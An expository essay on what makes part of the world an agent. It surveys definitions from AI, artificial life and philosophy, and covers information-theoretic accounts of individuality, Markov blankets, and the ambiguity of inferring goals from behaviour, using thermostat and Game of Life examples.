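# What makes part of the world an agent, and where the agent ends and its environment begins

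## What does it mean to call part of the world an agent?

An agent is something that acts. In economics, biology, philosophy and artificial intelligence, the word usually also implies that it takes in information about its surroundings and acts to change them in pursuit of some aim. People are the standard example. Most animals count too, and many writers include bacteria, robots, computer programs and, more controversially, companies and nation states.

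A bacterium is a patch of chemistry in a pond, and the same physical laws hold in the patch and in the water around it. Biehl (2018) starts from this difficulty in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis in artificial life. If the same laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, and those laws determine everything that happens in both, what is the difference between the two volumes? To answer that question, a definition of agency has to pick out part of a larger process and give a reason for treating that part differently from the rest.

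A thermostat is simple enough to describe completely. Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of one whose sensor sits in a room and produces one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK". The thermostat can turn the heating on or off, and it follows two rules. If the signal is "too cold", it turns the heating on, and if the signal is "temperature OK", it turns the heating off. Turning the heating on doesn't guarantee a warmer room, because if someone has left the door open, the heater may run all evening without warming it.

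Calling the thermostat the agent doesn't settle where the agent ends. If the agent is only the unit on the wall, its output is the closing of a switch, and the heater is part of the environment, along with the air and the door. A broken heater is then a problem in the environment. If the agent includes the heater as well, its output is heat, and a broken heater is an internal fault. This question is easy to overlook. Wooldridge lists "heating on" as the thermostat's action without saying whether the heater is part of the agent, though the omission does no harm in a textbook.

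A sub-process is a part of a larger process that someone singles out for description by drawing such a line, called the boundary. It receives inputs from the rest of the process and sends outputs to it. An agent is a sub-process that someone describes as having an objective and being able to affect its surroundings. The environment is everything else in the description, including other agents, such as the person who keeps opening the door. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter of an AI textbook, calls the agent and its environment together a world.

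The two sides of the boundary affect each other in a loop. The air temperature determines the signal, the signal determines the position of the switch, and the switch, through the heater, determines the temperature a few minutes later and so the next signal. Textbooks draw this as two boxes joined by two arrows, one for observations going into the agent and one for actions coming out.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its output for each history of inputs. Wooldridge's thermostat has about the simplest policy possible, because its output depends only on the latest signal. Many real thermostats turn the heating on and off at different temperatures. For example, one might turn it on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it as it was in between. At 20 degrees, whether the heating is on depends on earlier readings as well as the current one.

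The objective is whatever we take the behaviour to promote. For the thermostat, we might write it as a score for each moment, such as minus the square of the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, so the best possible score is zero. Nothing in the wall unit calculates this score. *Agents Situated in Environments* describes preferences "embedded in the thermostat" and adds that the thermostat arguably does not know they are its preferences.

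The loop alone does little to distinguish the thermostat from the room. The room also has inputs (heat) and outputs (its temperature), and a rule connects them, so we could say that the room "senses" the heater and "acts" on the thermostat by warming or cooling it. But hardly anyone wants to call the room an agent. A definition therefore has to name something that the thermostat has and the room lacks, give a reason to exclude both, or accept both.

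### What the definitions add to the loop

One of the most widely quoted definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten definitions then in circulation and found this one far too easy to satisfy. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, including one that reads a file of hours worked and prints the pay cheques. They concluded that distinguishing agents from programs requires restricting what counts as at least one of environment, sensing and acting.

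Franklin and Graesser also tested other definitions against the payroll program. Pattie Maes of MIT had defined agents as having a complex, dynamic environment and a set of goals to realise in it, and they were not sure this excluded the program. An IBM white paper had defined agents as having "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether the program would qualify if it called itself on a certain day of the month.

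Franklin and Graesser define an agent as a system that is situated within and part of an environment, and that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. Most of the exclusions come from two requirements, that the system act over time and that its actions affect what it later senses. A payroll program fails both, because it runs once and then lies dormant until called again, and its output would not normally affect what it reads next time. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected errors as someone typed might well pass. A thermostat also passes. Franklin and Graesser put it at the very bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an absurdly simple control structure, and accepted its inclusion as a risk of having a definition.

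Their claim that most ordinary programs fail to qualify however widely the environment is defined seems too strong. If the payroll program's environment includes the whole firm, staff whom it underpays will leave, and that will change next month's file of hours. If the program is taken to include the calendar that triggers it, nothing outside has to call it. The word "normally" excludes these cases, but what normally feeds back depends on how much of the firm one chooses to describe. Their objection to Russell and Norvig therefore also applies to their own proposal, though in a milder form, because once somebody has fixed the description, whether the output reaches the later input is a matter of fact.

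Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in the dark. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends. On that view, a system can be an agent in a setting where it achieves nothing. The conflict may be partly verbal, because "agent" is used both for a system that can act under some conditions and for one that is in a position to act now.

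At about the same time, Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed what they called a weak notion of agency, with four properties. The system has autonomy, meaning that it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and state. It also has social ability (it communicates with other agents), reactivity (it responds in good time to changes in its environment) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative toward goals rather than only responding). The notion is weak compared with a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation, as Bent (2025) recounts in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*.

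A thermostat doesn't communicate with others and takes little or no initiative, so it doesn't meet even the weak notion of agency. Wooldridge's 1999 chapter uses a less demanding definition, in which an agent is a computer system, situated in an environment, that can act autonomously to meet its "design objectives". The other three properties now distinguish an *intelligent* agent. Under this definition, any control system is an agent, including a thermostat.

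The phrase "design objectives" places the aim with the designer. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" sounds stricter, but in practice it isn't, because they allow the agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed in. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who study adaptive behaviour and minimal life, object in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of agency rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They set a stricter standard with three conditions, and argue for each from cases.

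The system must first be an individual, which on their account means that it marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group parts in any convenient way. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer "the workplace", but nothing in those objects holds them together as one thing. If every agent got its boundary from an observer, then each observer, being an agent too, would need another observer to supply its boundary, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and repairs its own membrane. The argument shows that some boundaries must come from something other than an observer, but it is less clear that it shows all of them must. If the regress stops at a person, who is a self-maintaining organism, it is hard to see why that person could not then draw a boundary around a thermostat.

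The system must also be the source of what it does, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. This turns out to be hard to pin down. One might look at who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. One might look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it follow nearly the same path, apart from a split second at the start. So Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which the two interact:

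dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are the loop again, and they are symmetrical: each side changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry is all in the third. During some interval T, the state of the system changes some of the conditions p under which it and the environment interact. The diver's muscles do this when they turn an interaction with solid ground into free fall. The environment typically does nothing of the kind in return, though Barandiaran and colleagues allow that it can happen by accident. (A draught that blows the door open would be a case in our room.)

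Finally, there must be a norm, a standard by which the activity can succeed or fail. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual who supplies all the energy for their tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because no norm applies to them. Planets are not agents either, since a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The norm must also come from the system itself, not just from an observer who judges the behaviour adequate. A kitten has a norm of its own, which is to stay within the range of temperatures it can survive. But when its mother pulls it close for warmth, she is doing the work, so the kitten is not the agent in that interaction. A bacterium that swims toward its food meets all three conditions.

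Barandiaran and colleagues base their three conditions on a single kind of organisation. An agent is a network of processes, each depending on at least one other and supporting at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment is whatever outside the network both affects it and is affected by it. The network regulates its exchanges with that environment in ways that help to keep some of its own processes going. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such a network, so the definition doesn't restrict agency to living things. It does exclude the thermostat, because nothing in the wall unit begins to decay when the room gets cold, and a householder chose the target of 20 degrees.

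Biehl turns the rough consensus that Barandiaran and colleagues found in the literature into a working definition, Definition 64 of the thesis. An agent is a distinguished entity, contained in a "strictly larger system", that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Because the system must be strictly larger, something else has to exist for as long as the agent does, so a thing that filled its whole universe could not be an agent. The definition also makes agents a subset of entities. A soap bubble, for example, may well be an entity without being an agent. Identifying agents therefore first requires an account of what counts as an entity, and that account must be broad enough to include every agent.

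Biehl is far more permissive about goals than Barandiaran and colleagues, accepting any goal, whether or not it serves the agent. The thesis proposes formal definitions of entity, action and perception, but not of goal-directedness, as Biehl acknowledges.

### The boundary in recent computing definitions

Language models that call tools and run for hours have renewed interest in older definitions of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes definitions from Maes, Russell and Norvig, and Franklin and Graesser before adopting its own, which requires, among other things, that a system generate actions toward an objective and be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. Bent complains that the word "agent" now covers too much. For example, two papers at the same conference had "agents" in their titles, but one was about language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical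 decisions and the other was about reinforcement learning for games of hide and seek.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. It must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment. It must pursue objectives by planning over several steps, adapting its goals to circumstances. It must also keep and update a representation of its environment's state between interactions. These requirements include a robot vacuum cleaner but exclude a simple chatbot.

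*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent by four components: a goal specification, a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system is running, a memory, and an interface consisting of the available actions and observations. The policy generator is meant to exclude systems that follow a policy fixed in advance. Foster's example of such a system is the Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the actual state of a group of computers with a desired state and applies known corrections when the two differ. The requirement would also exclude a thermostat, which works in the same way.

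This exclusion may not mark a fundamental difference. If a policy is any rule that maps histories of inputs to outputs, then a system that generates plans from its goals and memory also has a policy, though a very complicated one that nobody wrote out. Foster grants that a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) is a fixed function while in use, and treats the distinction as a matter of degree.

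This definition still requires sensing, acting and aiming, but it sets a higher standard for aiming. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat compares temperatures with a setpoint and keeps to it but does not appraise what matters. The treatment of the boundary has hardly changed. Both Bent and Foster apply their tests to "a system" or "a computational entity", which means that somebody has already decided where the system ends.

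Where we draw the boundary can decide whether a system counts as an agent. For example, a language model might write commands that a separate program carries out, and the program might store notes in a file for the model to read next time. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the system turns text into text and has no memory, so it fails both Bent's test and Foster's. If we draw it around all three pieces, the system plausibly passes both tests when given a task of several steps. The computers do the same thing in either case. Bent comes close to this issue by calling language models with tools an edge case and saying that the verdict depends on how the tools are integrated. Foster lists the interface, which is in effect the boundary, as one of an agent's four components but gives no method for finding it.

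### Three questions inside one word

The definitions disagree less than they seem to, because "is it an agent?" combines three questions: what the thing is, what it aims at, and what it can do. The cases above separate these questions. The person with the tremor is one definite thing and is moving, but the movement has no aim. The kitten is one thing with something at stake, but it is not the one acting. Franklin and Graesser describe a case with an aim and action but no lasting thing: a collection of scheduling programs that come together to arrange a meeting for their users, pursue that common goal, and disperse, perhaps never to form the same group again.

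Each of these questions is open for the thermostat. Whether the heater is part of it depends on how we define the thermostat. It might aim at 20 degrees, or it might have no aim, and the aim might belong only to the householder. Talk of its aim might also be just a convenient way of speaking, as when we predict a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. What the thermostat can do depends on whether the door is open.

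The answers also depend on one another. If we move the boundary to include the heater, the available actions change from opening and closing a switch to giving out heat. If we keep the boundary but change what we want to explain, we may no longer need to mention an aim. Someone deciding whether to insulate the room, for example, could treat the thermostat as part of how the building behaves in winter. *Agents Situated in Environments* gives the similar example of a dog, which we may need to model as having purposes if it is sniffing for drugs, but can treat as part of the environment if it is not. The chapter calls this a modelling assumption. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends this idea to every condition of agency, including the boundary.

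## How can a part of a larger process be picked out as one thing?

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, that changes in steps according to one rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, a live cell stays alive if two or three of them are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells is called a "glider". After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, and after twelve it has left the three-by-three block where it began.

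The cells of the grid stay put and only switch on and off, so no material travels when a glider appears to crawl across it. Every cell obeys the same rule whether or not a glider is there, and the rule has no term for gliders. A glider isn't much of an agent, but it is a useful example because we know the whole physics of its world, so we can't tacitly rely on a skin or a membrane to explain what makes it one thing.

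It is not obvious which cells belong to a glider in the Game of Life. A live cell placed next to the glider's five live cells can destroy it, so the dead cells around them matter too. Randall Beer, whose study of the glider Biehl builds on, looked for a network of local processes that recurs as the pattern moves, and drew the boundary around the cells that must hold fixed values for the network to recur. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) reports that Beer acknowledged a drawback. If a disturbance interrupts the recurrence and the pattern then recovers, his definition no longer treats it as the same thing.

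Collisions are a further problem. If two gliders meet and one comes out, one may have absorbed the other and survived, or both may have ended and a new one begun. A method that finds gliders separately at each moment can't distinguish these cases.

### Parts that make one another more likely

Biehl's thesis represents things in a grid as patterns rather than sets of cells, because a glider moves from cell to cell, and because the same cells would contain no glider if the grid had started differently. A pattern fixes the values of chosen cells at chosen times and leaves everything else open. It can cover different cells at different times, and it occurs in some histories of the grid and not in others. Most patterns, such as a scattering of unrelated cells over ten steps, aren't things, so we need a way to decide which ones are.

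Biehl and colleagues propose that a pattern is a thing, or "entity", if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Finding an arm makes it much more likely that the rest of a human body is nearby, but hardly changes the chance of finding a particular rock. Half a soap bubble lasts a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so half a bubble is nearly always found with the other half.

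To measure this, we divide a pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on. We then compare the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts, which is the probability the whole would have if the parts were independent:

score of a division = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …) ]

Biehl and colleagues call this score specific local integration. A pattern's *complete* local integration is its lowest score over all the ways of dividing it into two or more parts. The pattern is an entity if this lowest score is above zero.

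Suppose two cells are always in the same state, and each is live half the time. The pattern "both live" has a probability of 0.5, while the product of the cells' separate probabilities of being live is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, which is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Two cells can be divided in only one way, so this is also the minimum across divisions, and the pair counts as one thing. If the cells were independent, "both live" would have a probability of 0.25, the ratio would be 1, and the score would be 0 bits.

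A third cell shows why the definition uses the minimum. Suppose this cell is also live half the time but is independent of the equal pair. All three cells are then live with a probability of 0.25. If we divide them into three single cells, the score is log₂(0.25/0.125) = 1 bit, which looks like integration. If we instead divide them into the pair and the third cell, the ratio is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1 and the score is 0 bits. The minimum is therefore 0, so the three cells don't count as one thing. An average over all the divisions would have been positive, and the third cell would have been included.

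The same calculation applies across time. Biehl and colleagues apply it to a system of two cells that start live or dead at random, don't affect each other, and keep their values for three moments. Dividing the system between the two cells gives a score of zero, so together they aren't one thing. Within each cell, the value at any moment determines the other two, and the complete local integration is 1 bit. The calculation detects this simple persistence without a prior specification of how earlier and later moments should be similar.

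In a cell that keeps its value for three moments, four sets of moments each score 1 bit: the first two, the last two, the first and third, and all three. One unchanging cell therefore contains four overlapping entities. This complicates a theory of agents, because Biehl defines what an entity perceives by comparing the futures open to entities that share its past. The definition is only sure to give a unique answer if different entities with the same past never occur together, but in this cell they do.

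Biehl and colleagues also prove that the same entities can be found by dividing up a complete history of a system. They score every possible division, and a division scores low when its pieces are close to independent, or even make one another less likely. They then discard any division that could be made finer without raising its score. In the divisions that remain, every piece is either a single cell at a single moment or an entity, and every entity appears as a piece of at least one of them.

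That is some evidence that the definition isn't arbitrary. But Biehl and colleagues concede that they know of no independent problem to which these entities are the best solution, and that without such a problem the entities might be artefacts of an ill-conceived approach.

They also lacked the computing power to test a glider. Six cell values can be divided up in 203 ways, counting the one that leaves them whole. A three-by-three block followed for four steps has 36 values and more than 10³⁰ ways to divide them, and a full search would have to go through these divisions for every candidate pattern. Their pictures of colliding gliders come from a simpler one-dimensional grid and were made by hand to illustrate what an answer might look like.

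Nothing in the Game of Life happens by chance, so the test's probabilities have to come from an assumption about how likely each starting state is. For systems like this, Biehl and colleagues give a formula that treats all starting states as equally likely and counts how many of them lead to the pattern. That assumption is reasonable, but we have to make it before we can apply the test, and someone who expected mostly empty starting grids would get different probabilities and possibly different entities.

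### How well a system's present predicts its future

The idea that an individual is a single body is hard to apply to ant colonies, viruses and microbial mats. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose instead that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. In their account, individuality can come in degrees and exist at several levels at once, so an ant and its colony can each be individuals to some degree.

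They divide the variables into a system S and an environment E, and ask what we can predict about S′, the system at the next moment. Their measures use mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. A vertical bar marks what we already know, so I(S′;S|E) is what the system's present tells us about its future if we already know the state of the environment. Krakauer and colleagues name three quantities:

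- I(S′;S) is organismal individuality, or how far the system's present predicts its future when we ignore the environment.
- I(S′;S|E) is colonial individuality, or how much the system's present adds to a prediction from the environment.
- I(S′;E|S) is environmental determination, or how much the environment adds to a prediction from the system.

The organismal and colonial measures can give opposite results for the same system. Let the system's state S and the environment's state E be fair, independent bits, and let the system's next state S′ be S XOR E, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If we know only S, S′ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it depends on E. So the organismal measure, I(S′;S), is 0 bits, which means the system is not an individual at all. If we already know E, learning S takes us from a coin toss to certainty about S′, so the colonial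 measure, I(S′;S|E), is 1 bit, the highest degree of individuality a one-bit system can have.

Environmental determination is also 1 bit, by the same reasoning with S and E exchanged. There is only one bit of uncertainty, and the measures assign it to the system or to the environment depending on which we already know. The preprint *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives XOR as the standard example of a case where neither side alone predicts much and both are needed.

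Other one-bit rules give different combinations:

| Rule for the next state | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps its value and ignores a random environment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The system copies an environment that is random at every step | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The system copies an environment that never changes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The system takes the value S XOR E | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

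The row with the unchanging environment is the most worrying for the organismal measure. A parked car's shadow behaves like this, if we ignore the sun's movement. Its present position predicts its future position perfectly, but adds nothing to the prediction if we already know where the car is. Krakauer and colleagues see a high organismal score alongside a low colonial one as a mark of adaptation, since a well-adapted organism shares a lot of information with its surroundings. That may be right for organisms, but the scores alone don't distinguish an organism that has learned about its environment from a shadow, whose position is determined by its environment.

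Krakauer and colleagues also calculate the measures for a noisy system with two possible states, +1 and −1. Its next state depends on its own last state with strength α, on the environment with strength β, and on the product of the two with strength γ. When γ is zero, individuals are easiest to detect with either the organismal or the colonial measure when α and β are high. As γ grows, organismal individuality remains only where α is high, while colonial individuality is clearest where α and β are low. If α and β are zero, the next state tends to equal the product, which makes the system a noisy XOR. The colonial measure is meant for organisms such as microbes, which they describe as sharing little information with their surroundings and adapting through continual exchange with them.

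None of this determines where the boundary lies yet. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 ways for ten variables. Choosing the division with the highest organismal or colonial score doesn't solve the problem, because Krakauer and colleagues show that neither score ever falls when a variable is added to the system. No smaller system can therefore score higher than the largest one. They say that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they don't propose one.

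Krakauer and colleagues were more hopeful about this in the preprint. They suggested enlarging the system until further additions no longer improved prediction of its future. Adding the limbs of a second individual, for example, would be unlikely to help predict the first. This is true, but once those limbs are part of the system, the formula also measures how well they can be predicted, and their own past partly predicts them. The same problem arises with the two cells that keep their values and ignore each other. Each scores 1 bit alone, and together they score 2 bits, even though nothing connects them. Local integration gives the better answer here.

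*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to simulated ecosystems. It describes an informational individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and that becomes less predictable when anything is added to it. A measure that never falls as things are added would need some correction before it could be used to apply this standard. The paper treats the environment of a group of species as the total population of the other species, so it warns against confusing the informational boundary with the edge of the natural environment, which includes non-living factors that the model leaves out.

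A glider is a hard case for these measures because S has to be the same list of variables at every moment. A fixed block of nine cells carries little information about the glider's future once the glider has left it. We could use the glider's position as a variable instead, but we would first have to decide that there is a glider.

### Telling two copies apart

A grid can contain two gliders of exactly the same shape. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that we can't distinguish two exact copies by their contents, since a description of one also describes the other. But we can distinguish them by interfering. If we flip a cell in one glider, its future changes, while the other carries on as before, at least until the disturbance reaches it.

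Doubrovinski turns this into a definition. We take a region of the grid at some time and replace its contents with each possible alternative, leaving everything outside it unchanged. The region "transmits" to a later region if two conditions hold. First, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, we can reconstruct the replacement from the later region with only a few extra bits of information. Second, a short program can find the later region, given the rule and the state of the grid outside the original region. Without the second condition, we could assemble a "descendant" cell by cell from wherever the information ended up. The region is "separated" from a later region if, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the later region carries almost no information about the replacement.

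Doubrovinski proves that requiring a window's contents to change only slightly at each step is enough to follow an object only when the object is complicated. If the starting pattern is simple enough, the window can drift away from it into empty space while its contents change by no more than a few bits per step. A glider is about as simple as a moving object can be, so this requirement alone is unlikely to keep track of it.

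Doubrovinski also shows that two systems can have identical runs and still contain different individuals. To identify the individuals in a system, then, we sometimes need to know what would have happened if something had been different, however long we watch what does happen. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find individuals in a recording of an ecosystem or a brain.

The main worked theorem concerns a grid where each cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are live. A square parent region of side q splits into four separated individuals by step q. Whether this counts as a split depends on how many bits are "a few", so Doubrovinski grades a split by the range of thresholds for which it holds. For this rule, the range grows roughly with the square of q.

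### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic models, which represent variables as points and direct influences as arrows. Call the inside variables X, the outside variables Y and the blanket B. Once we know B, learning about Y tells us nothing more about X:

p(X, Y | B) = p(X | B) × p(Y | B)

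In a diagram of this kind, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, suppose a switch controls a heater that sometimes fails, and the temperature of the room depends on the heater and on whether the door is open. The heater's blanket contains the switch, the room temperature, and the door. The door is included because, if we know that the room is cold, learning that the door is shut makes it more likely that the heater has failed.

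The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to the free energy principle, a theory of how things persist. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the principle rests on the idea that adaptive systems occupy a small, bounded part of their possible states and maintain a partition between themselves and their environment. That partition is the Markov blanket, which gives a statistical definition of the boundary in the loop between agent and environment. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry influence outward. The internal states are supposed to behave as if they were inferring what lies outside and acting to reduce free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising the sensory states are.

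Biehl and colleagues object that this approach divides up the variables separately at each moment. If two things collide, it provides no way to decide which of them, if either, is the same thing as the one that exists afterward.

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, has proposed describing boundaries with a directed version of the blanket that includes time in its definition. The boundary has an active part and a passive part. At the next moment, the interior and the active part may depend on the outside only through the present boundary. Likewise, the outside and the passive part may depend on the interior only through the present boundary. Any dependence that bypasses the boundary is a leak, either inward or outward.

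This condition is easy to satisfy in the Game of Life, perhaps too easy. Any square of cells can be the interior, with the ring of cells around it as the active part and the next ring out as the passive part. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so no influence can cross both rings in one step, and there are no leaks. This holds whether the square is empty or contains a glider. Pearl's definition is similarly permissive, because every variable in a diagram has a blanket, including the heater, the switch and the door. A blanket may be necessary for being a separate thing, but we need a further reason to care about one blanket rather than another.

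*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding Markov blankets from data. It labels each small element as internal to an object, part of its boundary, or outside it. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow objects that move through a fixed medium, such as a flame travelling along a fuse. This is an advance on using a fixed list of variables, because a flame, like a glider, keeps moving to new parts of its medium.

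### Is a blanket in a model a boundary in the world?

Finding a Markov blanket doesn't settle whether it is a real boundary. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature conflates two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a model and a tool for the person using it. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that empirical work supports Pearl blankets, but that these are of limited use in philosophy. Friston blankets could help settle where a mind ends, but only with strong theoretical assumptions that the mathematics of blankets doesn't provide.

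A blanket depends on which variables someone included and how finely they described them, so finding one doesn't yet show that the world has a boundary there. In the heater diagram, the door is part of the heater's blanket, but no one would say that it is part of the heater's surface. If we remove the door from the model, the blanket gets smaller, but the heater doesn't change.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* drew many replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a modelling tool, but they think a sharp distinction misses the value of a continuum between the two readings. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a more realist view of blankets. *There is no “inference within a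 model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.

The continuum is plausible as a description of scientific practice. A blanket that reappears in many models, built from different variables, looks more like a feature of the world than one found only in a rough model of a single experiment. But to judge where a particular blanket lies on the continuum, we need evidence from outside the model. Interventions like Doubrovinski's are one possible source, since we can disturb one side of the blanket and see what reaches the other. Organisms that build and repair their own membranes may be another.

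### Boundaries without goals

Something can pass all of these tests without aiming at anything. A soap bubble is the standard illustration of local integration, a cell that never changes predicts its own future perfectly, and an empty square in the Game of Life has a leak-free boundary. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish persisting from being alive, and say that an account of individuality must also specify the machine that produces the behaviour, including mechanisms that monitor internal states and correct deviations. Their three measures don't test for such mechanisms.

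The free energy principle describes persistent things as keeping themselves within a limited range of states, which seems to come closer to supplying a goal. But a marble at the bottom of a bowl also stays within a limited range, and it returns there after a push. Either that is enough for the marble to have a goal, or having a goal requires something else, which a bacterium or a thermostat has and the marble lacks. We can't find out what that is by drawing a more precise boundary around the marble. The boundary may not even have to come first, since some accounts describe goal-directed behaviour without drawing one.

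## When does a system have an objective of its own?

We can describe a marble in a bowl as trying to reach the bottom, and whatever the marble does will fit that description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. It also describes a broken thermostat that always outputs a setting of 20 degrees, and so might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. If we can find a goal to fit a system whatever it does, we learn nothing about the system by finding one, so a useful test for goals must be one that a system can fail.

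### Why every behaviour fits some goal

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, gives this problem an exact form. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward, from a policy to a reward function that would make it optimal. But if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a total of zero, so all of them are optimal. The zero reward therefore fits any behavior, whether a chess champion's or a marble's. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces this result to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000.

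Some of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which policies are best. Two reward functions may also have the same optimal behaviour in one environment and different optimal behaviour in another. We can tell these apart by watching an optimal system in more environments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a worse ambiguity, which appears once we allow that the system may make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess probably wanted to win, so we can't infer goals from results alone.

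Suppose we split a system into a reward function R and a "planner" p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the system's skill and biases. The pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output π.

That planner looks like a cheat, and the usual way to rule out cheats is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that the preference doesn't help. Three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

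- a reward of zero, with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward;
- the negative of that second reward, with a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward.

Running p on R reproduces π for any pair that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum complexity. This reasoning assumes a programming language in which those extra lines are short, since one could invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name.

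Simplicity can't even settle whether a system has a particular objective or the opposite one. If a planner p and a reward R fit the system's behavior, then the reward −R fits equally well when paired with a planner that flips the sign back before applying p, and this description is only about two minus signs longer. For example, a thermostat can be described as good at keeping the room near 20 degrees or as very bad at keeping it away from 20 degrees.

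Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has a weaker effect for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. The conjecture is plausible for people but seems less likely to hold for a thermostat, whose sensible description is about as short as the absurd ones.

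To get any further, we have to assume something about how systems turn goals into actions, and each method below relies on such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions "normative" because we can't derive them from observation alone.

### Goals against rules

Dennett answers by asking which way of describing a system is most useful for predicting it. In the *physical stance*, we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the *design stance*, we predict it from how the system's designer meant it to work. In the *intentional stance*, we predict that the system will do whatever is rational given its beliefs and desires.

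Describing a system by a goal can therefore be a mistake, because another description may explain its behavior better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. For a neural network that plays Go, the goal is the better description. A mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, even if the network only reacts to the current board and never looks ahead.

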